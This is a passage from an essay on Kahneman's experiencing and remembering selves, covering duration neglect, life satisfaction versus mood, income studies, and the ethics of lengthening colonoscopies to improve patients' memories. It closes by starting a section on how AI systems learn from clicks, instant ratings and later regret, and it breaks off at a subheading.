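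### Memories as later experiences

Kahneman and Riis point out in *Living, and thinking about it* that to say how a past episode felt, people have to retrieve their feelings accurately and then combine them sensibly. Duration neglect is mostly a failure to combine them sensibly. Ariely and Loewenstein's experiment with sounds showed that it is not universal, so the premise about later ratings holds for many ratings but not all.

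The calculation leaves out these ratings but still counts the pleasure or pain of remembering an episode, which Read distinguishes from judging it. Kahneman used to tell of a man who was enjoying a recording of a symphony until a terrible screech near the end, which the man said had ruined the whole experience. Kahneman replied that it had ruined only the memory, since the man had already enjoyed most of the music. That seems right about the time he spent listening, but if he still winces whenever he thinks of the symphony, each wince is a new experience that lowers the total.

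A short trip can therefore be better than a longer one that was just as pleasant. Suppose someone can spend three days watching the northern lights or a week on a beach. On either trip she would be awake 14 hours a day and feel 2 points better than she would at home. She would hardly think about the beach again, but for three years she would spend 15 minutes a week remembering the northern lights or telling people about them, and feel 3 points better than usual while she did. That adds 39 hours. If we multiply hours by points, the northern lights give her 84 during the trip and 117 afterward, for a total of 201, while the beach gives her about 196.

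| | Northern lights | Beach |
|---|---|---|
| During the trip | 42 hours × 2 = 84 | 98 hours × 2 = 196 |
| Remembering it over three years | 39 hours × 3 = 117 | 0 |
| Total | 201 | 196 |

The result depends heavily on how much time she spends remembering. At five minutes a week, it would take almost nine years for the short trip to catch up. Kahneman suspected that people spend very little time on their memories. In a 2010 talk, he said he had spent about 25 minutes over four years thinking about a three-week trip to Antarctica, one of the best holidays of his life. At that rate, memories would make almost no difference to the choice between the trips.

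Memories could matter more for brief episodes. In the cold-water experiment, the extra 30 seconds added about 194 point-seconds of pain, where a point-second is one point on the pain scale for one second. If a student found the short trial one point more unpleasant to remember than the long one, he would have to think about it for a little over three minutes before the long trial became the better choice. There is no sign that the students thought about the cold water for that long, but someone might easily dwell that long on a frightening medical procedure.

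Total utility counts a memory only for how it feels to recall, so a false memory counts as much as an accurate one. If a miserable holiday becomes a funny story, every telling adds to the holiday's total utility. This reply will not satisfy anyone who thinks memories matter for another reason, such as being part of a person's understanding of her own life.

### Judging policies by how people feel

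According to Oliver (2024), in *Honouring Daniel Kahneman*, Kahneman proposed that governments choose policies that maximise the sum of people's well-being from moment to moment, instead of relying on what people expect or remember. Governments usually rely on stated preferences when something has no market price. To value a treatment, for instance, economists may ask how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a certain illness. If people answer seven, each year with the illness counts as 0.7 of a healthy year.

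In *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health*, Dolan and Kahneman argue that such answers are unlikely to reveal much about what different experiences are like. One reason may be that losses carry more weight in people's decisions than in their experience, as Kahneman had suggested earlier.

In 2005, Kahneman and Sugden considered whether governments could use experienced utility instead. They discussed two reasons why people predict their feelings badly. People underestimate how much they will get used to a change, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about, which Kahneman called the *focusing illusion*. In a study by David Schkade and Kahneman, students in California and the Midwest were about equally satisfied with their lives, but both groups expected Californians to be more satisfied. Comparing the two places presumably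 made them think about the weather, which people seldom do on an ordinary day.

Asking someone how much she would pay to avoid aircraft noise has the same problem, because the question makes her think about the noise. Kahneman and Sugden considered an alternative, the *day reconstruction method*, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and report how they felt during each. A government could then compare the reports of people who live under a flight path with those of similar people who don't. The method still relies on memory, but only of the day before, and it records how long each episode lasted.

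Better information about feelings doesn't settle whether a government may overrule people's choices. Kahneman and colleagues wrote in 1997 that they meant to reject the argument that people should be left alone because they generally know what is good for them, not to support paternalism. They thought the value of freedom and the risk of officials abusing their power were better reasons to leave people alone. Sugden goes further and would judge policies by the opportunities they give people.

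In 2015 they returned to paternalism in emails that Sugden later published in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024). Kahneman defended Thaler and Sunstein, but without appealing to experienced utility. He argued that people often recognise some of their choices as closer to their "true self", such as those they make when calm and with time to think.

Kahneman gave the example of people on their way to a play who have lost either their ticket or its price in cash, and who must decide whether to buy a ticket. In an informal study, people who considered the lost ticket first often said they wouldn't buy another, but then said they would buy one if they had lost the cash. Those who considered the cash first said they would buy a ticket, and gave the same answer about the lost ticket. Kahneman concluded that people trust their answer about the cash more. He accepted that comparing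 the two versions of a question doesn't always show which answer people trust more. When people saw that they had given conflicting answers about a policy, depending on whether it was described in terms of lives saved or lives lost, they were dumbfounded and had no sense that either answer was truer.

Sugden replied that Kahneman's approach requires people to have stable opinions about which situations bring out their true selves. He doubted that they do, for much the same reason he doubted that Joe has a settled view about cake.

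The true self that Kahneman describes in these emails may not want what feels best. Someone may decide, after calm and careful thought, to train for a marathon that she will hate running. Total utility could count against the marathon even though her true self wants it, so a government would need to choose between following total utility and following her true self. According to *Happiness fast and slow* (2024), Kahneman eventually came to think that how satisfied people are with their lives matters more than how they feel from moment to moment.

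## The argument for counting memory and judgement

Kahneman often attributed people's opinions of their experiences and their lives to a "remembering self", which he contrasted with the "experiencing self" that lives through each moment. The remembering self covers at least three different things:

- A *memory of an episode*, such as a student's impression that the longer trial in cold water was the less painful one.
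- *Satisfaction with life*, which is what people report when a survey asks how their life is going overall.
- A *considered judgement*, which is what someone concludes about an episode or a life once she knows how it felt, how long it lasted and anything else that matters to her.

A person can give conflicting answers about their own well-being. A mountaineer might remember a climb as less cold than it was. She might be dissatisfied with her life because she has been comparing her salary with her sister's. After rereading the diary she kept on the mountain, she might conclude that the climb was worth the cold.

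### What endorsement requires

The main argument for relying on people's judgements instead of a record of their feelings goes roughly as follows:

1. Something is good for a person in itself only if she would endorse it.
2. To endorse a whole episode or a whole life, she has to consider what happened at different times and how it fits together.
3. No feeling at a single moment does this.
4. So how good an episode or a life is for her depends on a judgement she makes across time, and adding up her feelings can't replace that judgement.

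The second premise concerns the period her judgement covers. People always judge at a particular moment, but they can think about last year and next year while doing so, whereas a pain rating given at 2:15 covers only that moment.

The philosopher David Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, defends a weaker version of the first premise, on which nothing can be good in itself for a creature that can't care about it. He assumes that a cow can't think of itself as existing over time, so it can't care whether it has one good hour or two. He concludes that a cow can be well or badly off at a given moment, but that its good and bad moments don't add up to a total.

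This is hard to accept. Suppose a vet can choose between a procedure that hurts a cow for ten minutes and one that hurts it just as intensely for an hour. On Velleman's view, the cow is badly off at more moments during the longer procedure, but the longer procedure as a whole is no worse for it. Most people would probably say the vet should choose the shorter one for the cow's sake. If they are right, adding up moments can make sense even for a creature that has no view about the total. People's ability to care about their lives as a whole would give them something extra to gain or lose, without making their moments matter any less.

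Velleman thinks that people necessarily live from one moment to the next and also think about their lives as a whole, and that what is good from either point of view is really good for them. He therefore doesn't think the longer view overrides the moment. A patient in severe pain can reject what is happening to her without considering the rest of her life.

The argument supports considered judgement best of the three things on the list. Endorsing an episode means endorsing what actually happened, and a student who picks the longer trial because he remembers it as milder is wrong about what he is choosing. Life satisfaction is an intermediate case. It concerns life across time, but people often answer survey questions about it quickly, so their answers are at best evidence of what they would conclude after more thought.

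Considered judgements also have problems. Someone may endorse a career at 30 and regret it at 60, even if she has the same facts both times. The more information we imagine her having, the less clear it is that the resulting judgement is hers, as Thoma argued about purified preferences. Alexandrova suggests showing people the record of their feelings and letting them revise it. This partly avoids the second problem, because a real person makes the judgement.

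### Lives that get better

Velleman also argues that how well a life goes is not the sum of how well off the person is at each moment. He compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and years of setbacks, and leads to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, and ends in misery. Even if every moment in one life matches an equally good moment in the other, Velleman expects most people to think that the life that improves is better. He only needs to claim that this opinion is reasonable, since anyone who simply adds up moments has to rule it out from the start.

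Kahneman and Riis give an example that seems to show the opposite. In it, we know only that a 60-year-old woman was much happier in one decade, her thirties or her forties, than in the other. They see no compelling reason why it should matter whether the happier decade came first.

Velleman could largely agree with them about this woman. He discusses the philosopher Michael Slote's case of two politicians, one who gains power after a long struggle and another who succeeds young and then loses power for good. Slote thought the first was more fortunate because goods that come late in life count for more. Velleman suspects that a politician who knew only that he would have ten successful years would not much mind whether they came in his thirties or his fifties. He would mind if he knew that the later success would complete a long rise to power and the earlier one would lead to a sudden decline.

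Velleman thinks the value of a life depends on how its events are related, not on their dates. A politician's years of struggle turn out to have been worthwhile if they end in an election victory. If he instead wins the lottery and retires, he may be just as well off from day to day, but the struggle was unnecessary. Similarly, ten unhappy years of marriage can lead to a happy relationship with the same partner, or to a divorce and an equally happy second marriage. Velleman thinks the first outcome can make for a better life, because the bad years contributed to the good ones.

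If this is right, no formula that uses only levels of well-being and their order could give the value of a life. Giving later years more weight wouldn't help, since the election and the lottery win could come in the same year and feel equally good. Velleman adds that happiness at other times, however great, may not make up for some bad turns in a life.

One objection is that the examples implicitly change how people feel. The lottery winner may spend his retirement wondering why he bothered with politics, and the remarried person may regret the lost decade. Velleman stipulates that the moments are equally good, but this is hard to imagine consistently, so our reactions to the examples may not be reliable. Another philosophical chapter, also called *Well-Being and Time*, defends the view that a life's story matters only when it affects the person's experience.

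Hersch and Weltman reply differently in *A new well-being atomism*, arguing that the value of a life can depend solely on the value of each of its moments and still reflect what Velleman cares about. Someone who took this view might say that winning an election after years of effort is a better moment than winning the same election by luck. Velleman would reject this because he thinks how well off someone is at a moment depends only on facts about that moment. On either view, a record of pleasure and pain would leave out part of what matters to well-being.

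Velleman's argument doesn't support relying on memory, because he claims that the improving life is actually better, not just that it makes a better story. Someone who wrongly remembers that her struggles paid off has a pleasant belief about her past, but the struggles were still wasted.

### The James Dean effect

People's ratings of whole lives also depart from simple addition, which might seem to support Velleman. In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi found that participants rated a wonderful life higher without extra, mildly pleasant years than with them. They called this the "James Dean effect", after the film star who died at 24. Mah and Bernstein (2019) give the number of extra years as five in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*.

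But Velleman's two lives contain equal amounts of well-being, while the longer James Dean life contains everything good in the shorter one plus five pleasant years. Someone who thinks the shorter life is better has to believe that the extra years made the longer one worse. Velleman allows that this can happen, since he thinks a person can rationally be willing to die with good weeks or months ahead if an earlier death would be a better ending. But the extra years in the study were merely less happy than the rest. Rozin and Stellar (2009), in *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, note that most research on endings has varied how pleasant they were, not what they meant.

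A simpler explanation is that participants rated the life's average quality. Suppose someone has 30 years at 8 and then 5 at 4. The extra years raise the total from 240 to 260 but lower the average from 8 to about 7.4. Averaging would also explain what Diener and colleagues called the "Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect", in which adding moderately bad years to a terrible life improved its rating. If the 30 years are at −8 and the extra 5 at −4, the total falls from −240 to −260 while the average rises from −8 to about −7.4.

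The average can't fully explain the result, because extra years in the middle of the life had a weaker effect than the same years at the end. Participants seem to have neglected duration and given the ending extra weight, much as the students did with cold water. People usually stop making this mistake when they can see that one episode contains another. Researchers could ask participants whether someone at the end of the wonderful life should refuse five more pleasant years. Few people would refuse those years themselves.

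Adding a lesser good doesn't always lower people's ratings, either. Mah and Bernstein gave sweets to 560 people aged 2 to 97 and asked them to rate how they felt about the sweets on a seven-point scale. Those who received only a Mars bar gave an average rating of 5.72, and those who received a Mars bar and then a lollipop gave 5.76.

Rozin and Stellar studied events after a person's death, which they think affect ratings of the life in much the same way as ordinary endings do. If a scientist's discovery saves many lives after her death, it seems reasonable to say that her life achieved more than anyone had realised. But the discovery's later effects can't change how happy she was, so if people also rate her as happier, their opinion of her life as a whole is probably influencing their answer.

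The ratings in these studies are therefore weak evidence for Velleman. They show that people don't judge lives by adding up moments, but not that people have good reasons for judging them the way they do. His cases about wasted and rewarded effort are more convincing, because people who know all the facts can still hold the same opinion about them.

### A holiday that will be erased

In *The riddle of experience vs. memory*, Kahneman (2010) asked his audience to imagine that at the end of their next holiday, someone would destroy all their photographs and give them a drug that made them forget the trip. He then asked whether they would still choose the same holiday. If not, he thought, their two selves were in conflict.

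Someone might change her plans for several reasons, though. Suppose she would swap a hard trek for a week on a beach. She may have expected to enjoy remembering the trek, but that pleasure is already part of total utility. Or she may have hoped to learn some Nepali or to prove to herself that she could finish. The drug would erase those gains too, and they are more than memories of how the trek felt.

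We can better test whether memory matters for its own sake by replacing the lost pleasure. Suppose that after taking the drug, she will spend just as much time enjoying memories of other trips, and will keep her Nepali. If she still objects to losing her memory of the trek, she cares about knowing what she has done, whether or not it makes her feel better. The argument from endorsement implies that this concern should count for something, because she has the relevant facts and still cares.

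Someone visiting a dying friend might not expect to enjoy the visit, and would probably still go if she knew she would forget it. Neither her mood during the visit nor her memory of it explains why it is worthwhile to her.

Kahneman wrote in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, "I am my remembering self", and added that his experiencing self was like a stranger to him (quoted in York University's *The Riddle Of Experience Vs Memory*, 2019). Yet he told the economist Tyler Cowen in *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (Conversations with Tyler, 2018) that he almost never went back to his photographs and had little empathy for people who relive their holidays. He thought that for many people a holiday is an investment in memories. People differ in how much they use those memories, so the same trip could be a good investment for one traveller and a poor one for another.

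### Income, mood and satisfaction

Whether we count people's moods or their satisfaction with life matters in practice because the two don't always rise and fall together. Kahneman and Riis describe a study of 1,018 working women in Texas who reconstructed the previous day. Income correlated at 0.20 with the women's satisfaction with life but at only 0.05 with their enjoyment. Divorced women were slightly less satisfied with their lives than married women but reported slightly better moods. Mood and satisfaction correlated at 0.38, which probably understates how closely they are related, since a single day is a poor guide to someone's usual mood.

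The best-known evidence that people's evaluations of their lives diverge from their emotional well-being comes from *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010), an analysis of more than 450,000 survey responses from the United States. Participants rated their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best possible). They also answered yes-or-no questions about whether they had felt various emotions during much of the previous day. Ladder ratings kept rising with income, but emotional well-being rose only up to about $75,000 a year.

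Kahneman and Deaton also compared income with other circumstances. In the table, 1 is the difference associated with having roughly four times the income, and negative numbers mean that people were worse off:

| | Positive emotions yesterday | Rating of life |
|---|---|---|
| College degree | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Headache yesterday | −4.45 | −0.78 |
| No time with friends or family yesterday | −7.13 | −0.75 |

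People with a degree rate their lives more highly than people without one, but their moods hardly differ, while headaches and spending the day alone matter much more for mood. This is partly to be expected, because the questions about headaches and company covered the same day as the questions about emotions.

Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such plateau. He used smartphones to ask 33,391 employed American adults how they felt at random moments, and collected about 1.7 million answers on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Each doubling of income went with about the same improvement in feelings, and this improvement was virtually the same above $80,000 as below it. Killingsworth suggested that the earlier questions had offered too limited a range of answers. Most people with high incomes had already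 given the most positive answers available, so the survey couldn't show whether richer people were happier still.

The two sides then worked together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, reanalysed the smartphone data and found a plateau only among the least happy 15 to 20 percent, whose feelings improved with income up to about $100,000 but very little beyond that. They suggested that money may not relieve the miseries that remain above this level, such as bereavement or depression. Among the happiest 30 percent, feelings improved faster above $100,000 than below it. They concluded that the yes-or-no questions had really measured unhappiness, much as a memory test that nearly everyone passes can detect dementia but can't rank healthy people.

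Even this smaller plateau is uncertain. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the joint analysis assumed a threshold at $100,000 and allowed happiness to jump there. When he estimated the curve's shape from the data, a curve with a plateau did not fit clearly better than a straight line.

*Economic development and emotional well-being* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling, 2026) compared 33 European countries using survey answers from 177,948 people. National income correlated at 0.85 with emotional well-being and 0.75 with life satisfaction, and the two kinds of well-being correlated at 0.81. Respondents reported their emotions over the past week, so the two may overlap partly because people rely on a general opinion of their lives when they recall how they felt.

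Income is therefore a much weaker example of a conflict between mood and satisfaction than it seemed in 2010. In Killingsworth's data, income still correlated more strongly with satisfaction (0.17) than with feelings (0.09), but both correlations are small. Typical happiness was only about five points higher, on a 100-point scale, in households earning $250,000 than in those earning $15,000.

In 2006, Kahneman and colleagues reported that people overestimate how much a higher income would improve their mood, and attributed this to the focusing illusion. The same illusion can distort people's ratings of their satisfaction with life. Someone who has just been thinking about her salary may rate her whole life by it, and would give a different answer after thinking about her friends.

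Kahneman and Riis give another reason for caution. The gap in life satisfaction between France and the United States was about as large as the gap between employed and unemployed Americans. They found it implausible that the French and Americans differed that much in how they actually felt. The French also rated their health lower than Americans did, but lived three years longer. Perhaps the French are less inclined to describe their lives favourably. If so, an adviser who relied on satisfaction scores might try to fix lives that were going well.

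### How Kahneman changed his mind

In 1999, Kahneman treated satisfaction as a flawed measure of objective happiness. He and Riis withdrew this view in their later chapter. They wrote that people's evaluations matter in their own right because they influence decisions and because "people care deeply about the narrative of their life". They still supported measuring experience. They imagined one country whose people are cheerful but dissatisfied and another whose people are satisfied but often sad or angry, and expected most people to think the cheerful country was doing better.

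In 2018 he went further, telling Cowen in Conversations with Tyler that he had left the field partly because people don't seem to want the happiness he had been trying to measure: "They actually want to maximize their satisfaction with themselves and with their lives." People enjoy spending time with friends, for instance, but do less of it than they would if enjoyment were their main aim. He also said of memory, "It's the only thing we get to keep." When Cowen asked about his own life, he said he had maximised neither happiness nor satisfaction.

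He didn't think especially highly of satisfaction. According to Quartz's *A Nobel Prize-winning psychologist says most people don't really want to be happy* (2018), he thought it depends mostly on comparisons. In 2022 he said that life satisfaction largely reflects conventional success. He also described his change of mind more cautiously: "I gave up on happiness as the solution." He said he had not adopted life satisfaction in its place, but had become baffled and moved on to other problems.

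The economist Paul Dolan replied that people don't all want the same thing. When he asked a few hundred students at the London School of Economics, 60 percent preferred high life satisfaction and 40 percent preferred to be happy from day to day. Dolan added that people's goals may be a poor guide, since Kahneman had helped show how badly people predict what they will feel.

Dolan's second point is a good reason not to treat every goal as well chosen. But it depends on the assumption that people pursue their goals in order to feel good, and Kahneman argued that they often don't. Someone who knows that medical school will make her miserable for years, and still wants to be a doctor, hasn't necessarily predicted anything wrongly.

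Kahneman's reasoning has another gap. Even if people aim at lives they would be satisfied with, satisfaction itself may not be what they want. A father who wants his children to do well would be just as satisfied if someone falsely convinced him that they were thriving, but he would not regard this as getting what he wanted. If satisfaction were the goal, a government could serve its citizens by misleading them about how their lives were going. This is a further reason to prefer considered judgement, because satisfaction raised by deception doesn't show what people would conclude if they knew the truth.

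### One person giving different reports

The experiencing self and the remembering self are poorly described as two people in a dispute, with a third deciding whose interests come first. Kahneman and Riis estimate that a moment of experience lasts up to three seconds, so that a 70-year life contains more than 500 million of them, and they write that the experiencing self "barely has time to exist". Something that lasts three seconds can't have a view about how to balance this afternoon against next year. People also remember at particular moments, and remembering feels like something, so the remembering self would have to be an experiencing self too.

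It is simpler to say that one person gives different reports because she is answering different questions. She can give very different answers to "Does it hurt?", "How was it?", "How satisfied are you with your life?" and "Knowing all this, are you glad you did it?" without disagreeing with herself. This fits Velleman's view that a person's interests are divided between the moment and the whole life, but that both sets of interests belong to her. Other philosophers accept that people have more than one point of view on their lives but doubt that there are only two, since someone can also care about how a day or a decade goes.

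This affects what a person may reasonably do to herself. If she trains for a race through months of discomfort, she is both the one who suffers and the one who later feels proud, so she can decide that the exchange is worth it. But she also can't dismiss the discomfort as a stranger's, although Kahneman's remark about his experiencing self might suggest that she could.

Knowing that there is only one person helps to identify which reports conflict. The mountaineer can truthfully say both that she was miserably cold and that she is glad she went, but if she says that it was never very cold, her diary shows that she is wrong. Knowing this doesn't settle how much discomfort a finished race is worth, and Velleman doubts that the two can be compared on a common scale.

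## Lengthening a painful procedure to improve the memory of it

Doctors can sometimes leave a patient with a milder memory of a painful examination by making it last longer. In the 1990s, researchers tried this on 682 people having colonoscopies in Toronto. The trial is a useful test of the arguments for putting experience or memory first, because the doctors had to cause some discomfort to produce the better memory. The memory might also affect whether patients came back for an examination that could save their lives.

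### What happened to the patients

*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports that staff assigned each patient a sealed envelope and opened it only once the colonoscope was fully inserted. The doctor then finished as usual for 345 patients, but for the other 337 left the tip resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. The patients had agreed to take part in a study, but nobody told them about the extra time. Kahneman and colleagues called the extra time mildly uncomfortable and certainly worse than having the instrument out, though many patients found it less painful than the moments before.

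During the colonoscopy, patients rated their pain every minute on a scale from 0 to 10. Once the sedatives had worn off, they rated the total discomfort and ranked the procedure among eight unpleasant experiences.

| | Usual procedure | Lengthened procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Remembered discomfort (out of 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
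| Ranked colonoscopy worst of the eight | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Had another colonoscopy (typical follow-up of 5.3 years) | 48% | 53% |

The differences in final pain and in memory are unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in return visits could easily be. The odds of returning were 18 percent higher after the lengthened procedure, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 percent lower to 59 percent higher.

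Redelmeier and colleagues then adjusted for three things that made patients more likely to return: an earlier colonoscopy, coming for a follow-up, and abnormal findings. All three happened to be less common in the lengthened group, so the adjustment raised the estimate to 41 percent (2 to 96 percent). Adjusting was reasonable, but the researchers chose these factors because they predicted returns in the same data, and the interval only just excludes no effect. Only about 120 patients had come for screening, and among them the return rate was 49 percent in both groups.

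The researchers also measured memory only on the day of the procedure. The influence of peaks and ends may fade within weeks, as Li and colleagues note, long before most people would need another colonoscopy. Results were more encouraging in a more recent trial, *Adding a nonpainful end to reduce pain recollection of Pap smear screening* (Yen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), which added a painless step to the end of cervical screening tests. Five minutes later, women who had the extra step remembered their pain as 2.1 out of 10, compared with 3.1 for the others. They still remembered less pain a year later, and were more willing to have another test.

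People who are willing to have a test don't always turn up for it. National Taiwan University Hospital began a larger trial in March 2026 to find out whether the painless step increases attendance, and expects to finish in 2030.

### Three reasons for the extra minutes

Adding an unpleasant stretch to a procedure can't raise its total utility, so a doctor who considers only how the procedure feels should take the instrument out at once. A doctor who goes by how patients remember it should leave it in longer. She might care about the memory because she thinks a better one is good for the patient in itself, because she wants the patient to dread the next colonoscopy less, or because she hopes the patient will come back and any cancer will be found early.

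Someone who measures well-being by adding up moments of experience counts an hour of dread just as she counts an hour of pain. She also counts whatever the patient feels during any extra years of life. So she could support lengthening the procedure to reduce dread or improve health without giving memory any weight of its own. She disagrees with people who favor lengthening it for the sake of memory only if they think the better memory is worth having for its own sake.

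Suppose an 85-year-old is having her last colonoscopy and won't think about it again unless somebody asks. Extra minutes of milder pain would make her describe the procedure as slightly less painful if asked, and would have no other effect. It is hard to believe the doctor should add them. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asked whether a surgeon should prolong a painful procedure to let the pain tail off, and reported that neither he nor Kahneman could bring himself to recommend it.

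Broome suggested that this is because pain is bad in itself, whoever feels it and whenever it comes, whereas enjoyment matters because of how the person values it. If someone would rather a concert ended just after the best piece, we are happy to let her miss the pleasant music that would have followed. He compared this difference between pain and enjoyment with the common opinion that a couple has a duty not to have a child whose life would be full of pain, but no duty to have one whose life would be fun. He doubted that anyone could turn the contrast into a coherent theory.

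Beardman (2000), in *The choice between current and retrospective evaluations of pain*, rejects Broome's explanation and doubts the intuition behind it. A simpler explanation is that the concertgoer knows what she is giving up, while the patient doesn't know that her milder memory came from a longer procedure. If a patient knew that a gentle finish would lengthen the procedure and still asked for it, most of us would probably let her have it despite the extra pain. The intuition therefore seems to depend at least partly on whether the person understands the choice.

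### How much later benefit would be enough

If the doctor adds the full three minutes and the patient's discomfort during them is 1.7, the average for the last three minutes of the lengthened procedures, the patient has about 5 more point-minutes of discomfort. A point-minute is one point on the pain scale for one minute. A usual colonoscopy already contains about 100 point-minutes (3.7 points × 27 minutes).

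If remembering the procedure became half a point less unpleasant, the patient would have to spend ten minutes remembering it to make up for the extra discomfort. The half point comes from the difference in patients' ratings of the procedure, which may be a poor guide to how unpleasant it is to remember.

If she would spend two hours dreading her next colonoscopy, reducing that dread by only about 0.04 points would be enough. Only about half of the patients returned, so the average reduction among those who did would have to be about twice that. But nobody measured the Toronto patients' dread, and it may depend more on the worst moment than on the last. *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation* reports a trial in which 47 people finished an exercise test with two easier minutes. Their worst breathlessness explained 16 percent of the variation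 in how breathless they expected to be next time, compared with 11 percent for their final breathlessness.

If we take the unadjusted return rates at face value, an increase from 48 to 53 percent means that doctors must lengthen 20 procedures to get one extra patient to return. Each lengthening adds 5 point-minutes of pain, so 20 add 100, as much as a whole colonoscopy. The patient who returns then has another colonoscopy, which adds about 100 more. The health benefit of that extra examination therefore has to outweigh about 200 point-minutes of pain.

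Suppose that such an examination gives one patient in a thousand ten more years of life. That averages about 3.65 days per examination, or 3,500 waking minutes. If those minutes feel just one point better than neutral, the benefit is 3,500 point-minutes, far more than the extra discomfort. These health figures are invented, but they suggest that the discomfort would rarely outweigh the benefit if lengthening the procedure really brought back people who needed another examination. Redelmeier and colleagues note that repeat colonoscopies are not always necessary and that they did not know what doctors had told each patient about coming back.

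The difference in return rates also varied between patients. Among those with at most one of the three factors that predicted returning, 43 percent came back after the lengthened procedure and 32 percent after the usual one. Among those with two or three, the figures were 72 and 71 percent. A patient who would return anyway gets the extra discomfort without the health benefit, and she may know better than her doctor whether she would return.

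### Doing it without telling the patient

In *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, Armitage (2025) considers whether doctors may lengthen procedures in ordinary practice. Armitage thinks that doing so benefits patients by making them more likely to return. Armitage also thinks it is fair, because early treatment costs less and people who now seldom attend would gain most. Armitage describes the Toronto return rates as significantly higher after the lengthened procedure, but the difference was significant only after the adjustment.

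The main objection is about consent. Doctors don't have to explain every detail, such as why patients shouldn't eat before surgery, but Armitage argues that they should disclose whatever a patient is likely to find significant. Extra discomfort with no immediate medical purpose seems to qualify. Adding it secretly is also paternalistic, because the doctor replaces the patient's judgement with her own. Armitage denies that this is a nudge, since patients can't refuse something they don't know is optional.

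Doctors also have a duty not to harm patients unless the expected benefit is greater. Armitage points out that a doctor can't tell how bad the extra minutes would be for a particular patient without talking to her about them. Someone might try to defend the harm with the *doctrine of double effect*, which permits an act with a foreseen bad effect if it meets four conditions:

- *The act*: apart from its harmful effects, it is not wrong.
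- *Intention*: the doctor intends only the good effect, and does not intend the harm even as a means.
- *Necessity*: she can't achieve the good effect without the harm.
- *Proportion*: the harm is not too large compared with the good.

Armitage thinks lengthening a procedure probably meets the condition on the act and may or may not meet the one on proportion. It fails the condition on intention, because the doctor prolongs the pain as a means to a better memory, and the one on necessity, because there are other ways to get patients to return.

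The point about intention is doubtful. The memory presumably improves because the last minutes are mild, not because they hurt. If the doctor could make them painless, she would, and the plan should work at least as well. *How to reduce pain recollection* (2023) reports that in the cervical screening trial, the operator just held the instrument still for another 15 seconds, and the women remembered less pain. So the discomfort looks more like a side effect than a means. The point about necessity is stronger, and the doctrine wouldn't excuse the secrecy anyway.

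### Asking patients first

One solution is to ask patients before the procedure. Armitage worries that explaining the extra time might weaken its effect, much as a placebo may work less well when patients know what it is, and concludes that researchers need to test this. None of these trials did, because they all kept patients unaware of why the time was added.

A gentle ending might improve patients' memory of a procedure whatever they expect, unlike a placebo, which depends on expectation. In the cold-water experiment, most students could say which trial had been longer, yet most chose to repeat the longer one. But people who compare descriptions of a long and a short trial nearly always pick the short one, so an explanation that draws attention to the extra minutes might make patients judge the procedure more harshly because of them.

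Doctors could instead warn patients that they won't be told everything. In *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, Miller and colleagues (2005) call this *authorized deception*. People learn that a study will mislead them in some way before they decide whether to take part. Martin and Katz, in *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process*, tried it with 40 people who tested a fake painkilling cream. Most of those who were warned were glad of it. The cream reduced pain ratings by an average of 1.05 points among people who were warned and 1.40 among those who weren't. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 20 people in each group, the warning could have removed most of the effect without the study detecting it.

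A clinic could write to patients a few weeks before the examination. The letter would explain that the doctor can leave the instrument still for up to three minutes at the end, and that this is mildly uncomfortable but may make them remember the examination as less bad. Patients could accept, refuse, or let the doctor decide without telling them. This would answer Armitage's objections about consent and paternalism. It would also make the harm easier to justify, because each patient could weigh the discomfort against her own chance of skipping the next appointment.

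Someone who put off her last colonoscopy for years because she remembered the previous one with horror might well accept a longer procedure. She would be deciding, on reflection, to use her memory as a tool, without believing that the longer procedure hurts less. Someone who always keeps her appointments might refuse. If most patients refused, that would be a strong reason not to lengthen their procedures secretly, even if doing so would improve their memories of them. If patients accepted but the explanation cancelled the effect on memory, the clinic would have no reason to keep offering the longer procedure.

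### Making the worst moment less painful

Better pain relief could improve the experience and the memory together. Armitage leaves its ethics for later work, but notes that lowering the peak may do more for memory than improving the end. The table compares the two methods, using the Toronto averages for the usual procedure and assuming that pain relief takes 0.8 points off the pain for the three worst minutes:

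| | Usual procedure | Three minutes longer | Lower peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total pain (point-minutes) | 100 | 105 | about 98 |
| Average of peak and end | 5.3 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The peak-end rule predicts that patients will remember the two altered procedures as equally painful, but the longer one involves more pain. A doctor who uses pain relief can also tell patients exactly what she is doing. Where this kind of pain relief is safe and available, she seems to have little reason to add the extra minutes.

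The rule is only approximate. In the Toronto study, remembered discomfort correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with the worst pain (0.44) or the final pain (0.33), which suggests that doctors should try to reduce pain throughout. Redelmeier and colleagues also recommend being especially gentle at the end, which need not make the procedure longer.

Drugs do not always remove the pain. About nine in ten of the Toronto patients received some medication, and the worst pain still averaged about 8. Most had midazolam, a sedative that calms people but can also stop them forming memories. A doctor who increased the dose mainly to make a patient forget the pain would need the patient's consent to that purpose, just as she would for the extra minutes. A patient who agreed to the drug expecting it to make the examination hurt less would not have agreed to feel the pain and forget it.

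## What AI systems learn from clicks, instant ratings and later regret

A doctor can learn what a patient thought of a colonoscopy by asking her during it, asking her afterwards, or waiting to see whether she comes back. Companies that run social networks and chatbots can similarly count what people click on, ask for a rating straight away, or ask again once people know how things turned out. These signals often conflict, so a system that learns from one of them may do badly when judged by the others.

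### What each signal records

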